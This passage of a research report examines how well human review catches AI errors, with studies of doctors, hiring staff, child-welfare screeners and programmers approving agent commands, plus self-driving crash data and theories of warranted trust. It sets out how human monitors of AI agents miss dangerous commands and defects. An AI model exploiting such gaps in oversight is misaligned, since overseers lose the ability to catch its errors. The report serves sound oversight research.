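e × c × (average harm of the errors caught) > (1 − e) × f × (average harm of the errors introduced)

Suppose DocBot draws up 10,000 plans and gets 100 wrong. Ten of the errors could kill the patient, and each of these counts as 100 times as bad as one of the 90 minor errors. Without review, the total harm is (10 × 100) + 90 = 1,090 units. A doctor now catches eight of the ten lethal errors and none of the minor ones, and introduces minor mistakes into 2% of the good plans, or 198 of them. The number of wrong plans nearly triples, from 100 to 290, but the harm falls by more than half:

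(2 × 100) + 90 + 198 = 488

So a reviewer who raises the error rate may still be worth having, but only if the doctor's own mistakes are minor. If just seven of those 198 mistakes were lethal, review would do more harm than good. The doctor must also notice the worst errors, which aren't necessarily easy to spot. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others.

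### People and AI on the same tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The paper measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

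On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). A hospital that already has DocBot needs to know whether adding doctors' review beats DocBot alone. On this evidence, it tends to if the doctors are better at the task than DocBot, but not if they are worse.

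Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that changed the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate is 27% in both tasks. In the bird task, people cut the error rate by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the hotel review task, they raised the error rate by four points, so they must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though their analysis didn't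 test this.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may also have made mistakes that were missed by the audits, which covered only 30 papers at each stage.

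Both analyses combine very different tasks, so neither average predicts how well BetterTogether's doctors would do. They also measure everyday performance, such as accuracy and speed, and provide little evidence about whether people would stop a rare disaster.

### Frequent overrides in the wrong places

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid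 a lot.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both. The generic system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

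The advice still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair system did not, and those with the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which fits how often people rejected the advice but understates how much the generic system's bias affected the final decisions. People overrode the advice often, but their overrides were not concentrated where it was discriminatory, so they offered little protection. The incentives may have contributed, since the professionals were paid for picking productive applicants but not for being fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.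 They also asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Patients in Schaffernak's experiments trusted doctors more when the doctors reached their own view before seeing an AI diagnosis. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether this order helps people resist wrong advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which contradicted the evidence in the third case.

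In the case where the advice was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing it answered correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But once people in the first group had seen the advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right, which was not reliably different from the 34.2% in the other group at the same step.

Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the AI's wrong assessment, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose "medium". The evidence clearly pointed to the defendant's innocence, so "medium" was also a mistake, but a count of outright agreement with the AI would not include it.

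A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced the same pattern. People judged better before seeing wrong advice than after, but once both groups had seen the advice, only about 30% of each got all three misleading cases right. Judging first therefore gives the reviewer an independent opinion but doesn't ensure that they stick to it. Agudo and colleagues propose that a third person examine cases where the reviewer's first judgment and the AI's advice disagree. This would preserve the independent opinion, but only if someone records it before the advice appears.

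The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers deliberately made the evidence clear. People might well have followed wrong advice more often if the evidence had been ambiguous.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence for human review is the study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County that Green cites as an encouraging exception. The staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. A tool introduced in 2016 gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, making some scores too high or too low. The study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

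For the highest-risk cases, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They declined to investigate 34% of all the cases with this label and 43% of those that had it only because of the fault, so they had only a modest ability to tell false alarms from correct labels. Rejecting a correct label isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because the score covers just one of the considerations in that decision.

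Staff did better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to support for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

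De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from the one the tool would have produced with the right data. Their results therefore show that staff could catch a malfunction, which may be easier than catching the mistakes the tool makes when it works properly. During the malfunction, staff could still look up the correct records, which the tool lacked.

### Approving an agent's actions

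Staff in Allegheny County made one considered decision per call, whereas a programmer supervising an AI agent may face dozens of permission requests in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

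The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the check's rate did not change.

The testers also added little to the check. They stopped 143 commands, and the check missed only six of those. If either the testers or the check could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

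These figures are catch rates, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the check the default for many customers. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to explain.

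In real use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about plans, which they see less often and which describe the whole job.

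The severity formula shows why approval prompts might still be worth keeping. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands and refuse 3% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, they would stop about 14 dangerous ones and needlessly refuse about 3,000 safe ones. But a needless refusal may waste only a minute. Ignoring the time people spend reading requests, review would reduce total harm if a dangerous command did more than about 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal. This calculation compares review with having no safeguard, but Anthropic's users can use the check instead.

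Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings and may have done riskier work under manual approval, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

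### Confidence without detection

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that reviewers often don't know when they are likely to miss something. If they did, they might compensate for a low catch rate. In the experiment, 36 people each supervised a programming agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed in another third, and in the rest had a "silent" defect that passed the checks provided.

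The researchers separated perceived oversight (how confident and thorough people felt), behavioural oversight (what they did to check the code) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 whether or not people had fixed the defect. The share of people who fixed it ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

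In nearly every task, participants did more than run the required check, but their efforts failed at later steps, so inactivity was not the main problem.

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

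They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the provided example would not reveal this error, and neither would a general request for the agent to check its work. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Each reviewer tended to report being more thorough on the tasks where they had spent longer and found the defect. But reviewers who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others, so an organisation can't use these ratings to pick out its best reviewers.

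### Why reviewers miss errors

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's objections may be mistaken. The share of overrides that correct a real error, ignoring changes from one wrong answer to another, is

(e × c) / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

For a doctor who catches 30% of DocBot's errors and spoils 5% of its good plans, the share of overrides that are correct is 40% when DocBot is wrong 10% of the time, and less than 6% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A doctor who learns how these disagreements turn out has good reason to defer to DocBot. Deferring prevents many false overrides, but it also lets DocBot's rare errors through.

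Fatigue and habit can make reviewers less effective, although their effects are hard to tell apart from justified trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 code reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed the work of AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

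Justified trust could also explain this, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and it is reasonable to spend less effort on a source that has proved reliable. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation, because they expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. However, they had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The fall in Anthropic's experiment is harder to explain as justified trust, because every tester faced a dangerous command, though testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

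Many reviewers also lack the information they need. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two. The researchers later tested a clearer display with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to settle whether the display helped, but the result suggests that making review easier can increase reviewers' confidence without helping them catch more errors.

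Time pressure encourages reviewers to use shortcuts. In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, experienced developers described treating successful tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Anyone who did this would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some shortcuts are reasonable, since a developer who checked every line might save no time by using an agent. They become dangerous when the developer forgets that code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

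Automation bias may lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Agudo and colleagues cite a study of electronic prescribing in which false warnings that a drug was unsuitable increased prescribing errors by 56.9%. But their participants seldom accepted wrong advice outright, and the European professionals often rejected advice that would have earned them money. Automation bias is therefore one of several causes of reviewer error, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical could raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate.

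Reviewers' skills may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues revive the "irony of automation", an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The more work a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

### When reviewers do well

Reviewers tend to do well when they are better at the task than the system, as the people identifying birds were, or have information it doesn't, as the staff in Allegheny County did. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the staff's time to inspect the records, their authority to disagree and their experience of making the same decisions without a score. They couldn't test these explanations separately, because the county introduced the tool to everyone under the same conditions.

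Expertise in the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

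Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked the code no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence barely changed, so they did not get better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

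A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the result is only suggestive.

Giving people and AI different parts of a job may work better than having people check everything. Experiments that divided the work this way had better results in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but they may have differed in other respects, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. AI explanations made no reliable difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

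Some of the most useful human work may come before there is any output to review. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits on what an agent could do and worked through a plan with the agent before letting it start. At that stage, a person can add context about the job's purpose that the agent may lack. The interviews covered 17 people, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and did not measure whether these practices prevented errors.

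Good reviewers may be hard to replace. Staff in Allegheny County had learned to judge cases before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start the job with a score on the screen will learn to notice when it is wrong.

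## How mistaken confidence changes behaviour and risk

If a hospital uses an AI system much more because a reviewer checks its decisions, more people can be harmed even though each decision is safer. Catch rates and false override rates describe single decisions, but total harm also depends on the number of decisions.

### Harm per use and number of uses

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

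Suppose doctors' review cuts DocBot's harm per use by 10%, but the reassurance it provides raises use by 30%. Total harm then rises by 17%, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. With a 10% cut, any increase in use above about 11% raises total harm.

The expansion may still be a good decision, because the extra patients also get DocBot's benefits and would have faced some risk without it. Suppose BetterTogether used DocBot for 1,000 patients and 100 were harmed. With review, it uses DocBot for 1,300 patients and 117 are harmed. If doctors working alone would have harmed 20% of the extra 300 patients, or 60 people, the change lowers the total from 160 to 117. If they would have harmed only 5%, or 15 people, it raises the total from 115 to 117. The totals are equal when the doctors' own rate is about 5.7%. Faster or cheaper treatment would also favour expansion.

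Confidence can also increase the harm from each use, because people who feel protected may check less. People who feel powerless may avoid a fairly safe option and choose a more dangerous one. Most of the evidence for these reactions comes from outside AI.

### Control over personal data

*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, distinguishes between releasing information, other people's access to it and their use of it. Someone on a social network decides what to post but has little say over what friends or companies then do with it, and most of the danger comes from what they do.

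In their first experiment, 132 students filled in profiles for a campus networking site. The researchers told some that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Random selection halved the chance that anyone would see a student's answers, but also gave students less control over publication. Students answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions when publication was certain and 61.5% when it was random, so they disclosed less when the risk was lower.

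The lottery also halved the benefit of answering, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap was wider for intrusive questions. Uncertainty is a stronger alternative explanation, because the lottery added uncertainty as well as removing control. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) draws on an online field experiment to attribute seemingly inconsistent privacy behaviour to uncertainty about risk.

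The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication depended on the lottery, students answered fewer intrusive questions if both students and faculty could see the site than if only students could. When publication was certain, the audience made less difference, but the paper's test statistic and p-value for this comparison don't match, so it is unclear how much difference remained. Students worried more about privacy when a lottery might show their profile to other students than when both students and faculty would certainly be able to see it.

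In the third experiment, which had no lottery, the researchers asked 134 people ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs, and said they would publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. The others had to tick a box to give permission, either once for all ten answers or separately for each. People in the first group could prevent publication too, by skipping a question. Yet the share of answers that people gave and agreed to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than in the first group, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. A further group could also release their gender, age and country of birth, which makes a person much easier to identify. All of them did, and the share of answers they gave and agreed to publish was still 24 points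 higher than in the first group.

Brandimarte and colleagues think that explicit control eased people's worries about privacy. When they adjusted for those worries, the three effects fell to 22, 30 and 18 points. Worry accounts for only about an eighth to a quarter of the effect, and even that is uncertain because people reported their worries after deciding what to disclose. Perhaps ticking a box felt like agreeing to a polite request.

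No one came to harm in these experiments, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much the participants should have revealed. But participants responded to the control they could see and largely ignored changes in who could identify them or read their answers.

### Do safety devices make drivers careless?

Brandimarte and colleagues compare their results to seat belts, which they say save fewer lives than expected because belted drivers take more risks. Researchers call this risk compensation and have disputed its size since 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety rules that the United States had imposed on new cars in the 1960s. Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against speed, so making crashes less deadly gives them less reason to drive slowly. He used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have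 died without them, and found that about as many had died anyway. He concluded that more deaths among pedestrians had offset the fall in deaths among car occupants.

That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had mixed cars with vehicles that the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. John Graham and Steven Garber reworked the analysis in 1984 and found that other reasonable assumptions implied that the rules had saved lives. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav estimated the effect of seat belts by using the different times at which American states had made them compulsory. They found that belts reduced deaths among occupants, though by less than regulators had claimed, and found no significant increase in deaths among other road users.

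If a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, the driver would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. But pedestrians get no protection from the belt, so a 10% increase in crashes could mean 10% more danger for them. The evidence is against Peltzman's claim that riskier driving completely offsets the benefit, but it doesn't rule out some drivers taking slightly more risk.

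Drivers can compensate for added protection by driving less carefully only if they notice it. By the same logic, a visible but ineffective safeguard would be the worst kind, because people might take more risk without being any better protected. One example is a doctor's signature on a plan the doctor has not read.

### Driving instead of flying

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 for the first twelve months. In 2009, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for weather and other influences on road deaths and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001, and as many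 as 2,300 in total. Over three months, their monthly figure comes to nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate.

Jenny Su and colleagues questioned the explanation, finding that road deaths had risen in the Northeast without a matching rise in driving. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that driving had increased most near New York and in states where it was easiest to switch to a car, and that deaths had risen with the increase in driving. Stress and extra driving may both have contributed.

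None of these estimates separates the effect of feeling in control from other reasons for driving instead of flying. Drivers feel more in control than passengers, but people also dreaded another attack and faced longer waits at airports. Avoiding planes also wasn't obviously foolish in October 2001, when nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow.

### Trust in driverless cars

Self-driving cars are a better case for comparing feelings with outcomes, because researchers have recent measurements of both. In early 2025, 13% of American drivers said they would trust riding in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten said they would be afraid to, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that about 25% of 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 would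 feel comfortable riding alone in one. The two surveys' questions differ too much to tell whether attitudes improved.

Only 7% of the adults in the newer survey had ever taken such a ride. Of these, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Riding may reassure people, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have tried it.

Trust may affect people outside the car too. About a fifth of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would cross a road more readily if the approaching car drove itself than if a person were driving, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so as people who hadn't. If they act as they say, this would be risk compensation by pedestrians. Crossing more readily could be safe in front of a car that reliably stops, but dangerous if pedestrians mistake a driver-supervised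 car for a driverless one.

### Crash records without a driver

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared them with human drivers in four of those cities from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would probably lie between 60% and 76%.

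Companies must report scrapes that most drivers never would, so the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss around 140 to account for the whole difference. Many people also fail to report crashes that they should, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction by making human drivers look safer than they are. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

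Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271 million miles up to June 2026. It shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and the IIHS study also found fewer crashes. The size of the benefit depends on the measure, though. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's later figures show 90% fewer crashes with injuries.

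These comparisons have several limits.

- **Roads.** Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo has also recalled almost 3,900 taxis for driving into freeway construction zones, so its record on city streets can't simply be extended to them. Nor do the cities in Waymo's data get much snow.
- **Empty cars.** A taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, which flatters the injury rate, as the Inquirer points out. This can't explain why crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent.
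- **The average driver.** The human figures include people who were drunk, tired or distracted. A driver who crashes less than a third as often as average would do better than Waymo did in the IIHS study.
- **Deaths.** Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths on their own.

Empty journeys also add to total harm. If a taxi drives 1.5 miles for every mile it carries a passenger, it has 1.28 × 1.5, or 1.92, crashes per million passenger miles. Replacing a private car with it would still cut crashes, but by about half rather than 68%.

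### Crash records with a supervisor

Most cars that can steer themselves require a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that drivers' attention fades during this monotonous task and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The effect on crashes is hard to measure because the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets different rules for driver-supervised and driverless systems. Companies must report crashes involving driver-supervised systems only if they involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For driverless systems, they must also report some crashes that only damaged property.

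NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for distance driven, and companies do not have to report that distance. A maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-supervised systems was reportedly in use, and question how much the public can learn from such redacted records.

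*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, takes the most recent counts from NHTSA's files. Tesla also runs robotaxis. These had an employee on board as a safety monitor at first, but since January 2026 they have increasingly run without one.

| Vehicles | Who supervises | Reported crashes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2021–2024 | Nobody in the car | 64 police-reportable | About 50 million miles |
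| Tesla robotaxis, since July 2025 | Monitor on board | 19 of any reportable kind | Not given |
| Tesla robotaxis, to September 2026 | Nobody in the car | 24 of any reportable kind | Nearly 2 million miles |
| Tesla customers' cars, January–September 2026 | The driver | 950 in which airbags deployed | Not given |

The rows are not comparable. Tesla's airbag crashes rose to 950 from about 350 in the same months a year earlier, but customers also drove more miles with the system, and a larger share of those miles were in cities, where driving is harder. Motorhead states that crashes rose faster than miles. That would suggest a worsening record, but it doesn't establish the headline's claim that the cars are less safe than human drivers.

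Tesla's driverless robotaxis had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, but an unknown number of these were minor. If more than eight of the 24 crashes were serious enough for a person to report to the police, the robotaxis' rate would be higher than that of human drivers in the IIHS study. In July 2026, Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This is weak evidence, even setting aside what counts as notable. At the average human rate, the expected number of police-reportable crashes over that distance is 1.5, and the chance of having none is about one in five.

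In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a person was driving the car remotely. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also describes a crash that the official records classify as a remote operator's collision. According to Motorhead, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed in four of the five cases before the person took over. Because people were driving in the hardest situations, it is unfair to compare their driving with the software's. But these crashes show that human intervention can introduce errors on the road, as false overrides do in a hospital. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, so anyone who simply counted crashes would blame the software for them.

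These figures don't show whether a supervisor makes a self-driving car safer. That would require comparing the same software on similar roads with and without a supervisor, and knowing the mileage for both.

### Is lower trust a mistake?

Waymo's cars in Phoenix are less likely to crash than an average driver. People there who believe the opposite, and so drive themselves instead, make themselves less safe if they drive no better than average. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, the head of an association of state road safety offices, complains that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

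But the surveys ask about self-driving cars in general, and good evidence exists for only one company, Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others because they did not supply their driverless mileage. Someone who has never seen a Waymo car and has read about Tesla's crashes may reasonably be wary. They may also know that they drive better than average, though McKenna found that people expect fewer accidents as drivers than as passengers, which is a reason to doubt that belief.

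People may also want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people would accept the risk only if the cars were two to five times as safe. Waymo's 68% reduction in crashes makes its cars about three times as safe, and its 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them more than five times as safe. This record would satisfy many of these people if they knew about it and believed it.

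Better evidence might not change how much control people want. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were much more comfortable than people who hadn't, but they wanted this option just as much. This suggests that the desire for control is partly a preference and not just a judgment about crashes. It isn't proof, because respondents may think that taking over would prevent accidents. A survey could test this by asking whether they would still want the option if it made crashes more frequent.

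Responsibility may partly explain that preference. Mei and colleagues asked British residents about driving and air traffic control, and found that respondents generally trusted human operators more than AI and blamed them less. They blamed the human more only when the AI acted as a trainee alongside a human. So a passenger who gained the power to take over might also receive much of the blame for a crash.

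## Telling whether trust follows real safety

Suppose two passengers in Phoenix ride with Waymo, one because of its crash record and the other because the cars are clean and brake smoothly. Both are fairly safe for now. If crashes increased, the first would have a reason to stop riding, but the second would keep riding and feel just as confident as before.

### Trust that would change with the facts

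Trust follows safety if it would fall when supervision stopped working and rise when supervision improved. A patient who distrusts every hospital avoids false reassurance but also turns down good care. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, rather than simply to trust more. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of both mistakes: investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles.

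Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981, includes the same condition. It holds that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth. According to the summary in *Tracking Truth* (Arló-Costa, 2006), this means the person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because they would have read the same time an hour later.

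Most philosophers now reject tracking as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. One reason is that the requirement would let George know that he has hands, since he would notice if he lost them, but not that he is free of a demon tricking him into believing he has hands. If a demon were tricking him, he would still believe that none was. This objection depends on far-fetched deceptions, whereas supervision usually fails for ordinary reasons such as overwork, so tracking can still be a good test of trust. Realistic deceptions can also go unnoticed, though. A patient who relies on a hospital's outcome records wouldn't notice if the hospital forged them, because trust can only respond to failures that its evidence could reveal.

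A belief can also be right nearly all the time without tracking anything. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush restates tracking in terms of probabilities and discusses two hypothetical factory inspectors who check masks for health workers. One mask in 1,000 is defective. Smith approves every mask without looking, while Jones uses a detector that is wrong 0.3% of the time. Out of a million masks, Smith makes 1,000 mistakes and Jones about 3,000, so Smith is more accurate. But Smith approves all 1,000 defective masks, while Jones approves about three of them and rejects nearly 3,000 good ones. Roush accepts that a manufacturer worried mainly about waste might prefer Smith, though a nurse on an infectious ward would not.

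In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. They give the example of a user who trusts an AI system because of its polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the system as much as before. Unwarranted trust can still be correct, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also points out. Patients who trust an excellent DocBot only because its doctors sign everything have correct but unwarranted trust.

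This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system is, and measure their trust again. To test trust in supervision, they could simulate two hospitals, one where doctors catch 80% of errors and one where they catch 10%, and give patients only the information they would normally have. If patients trusted both hospitals equally, their trust would not be following safety. If they trusted the better hospital more, that would be encouraging but not sufficient, because the difference could still be far too small. For example, they might expect doctors to catch 95% of errors at the better hospital and 85% at the worse one.

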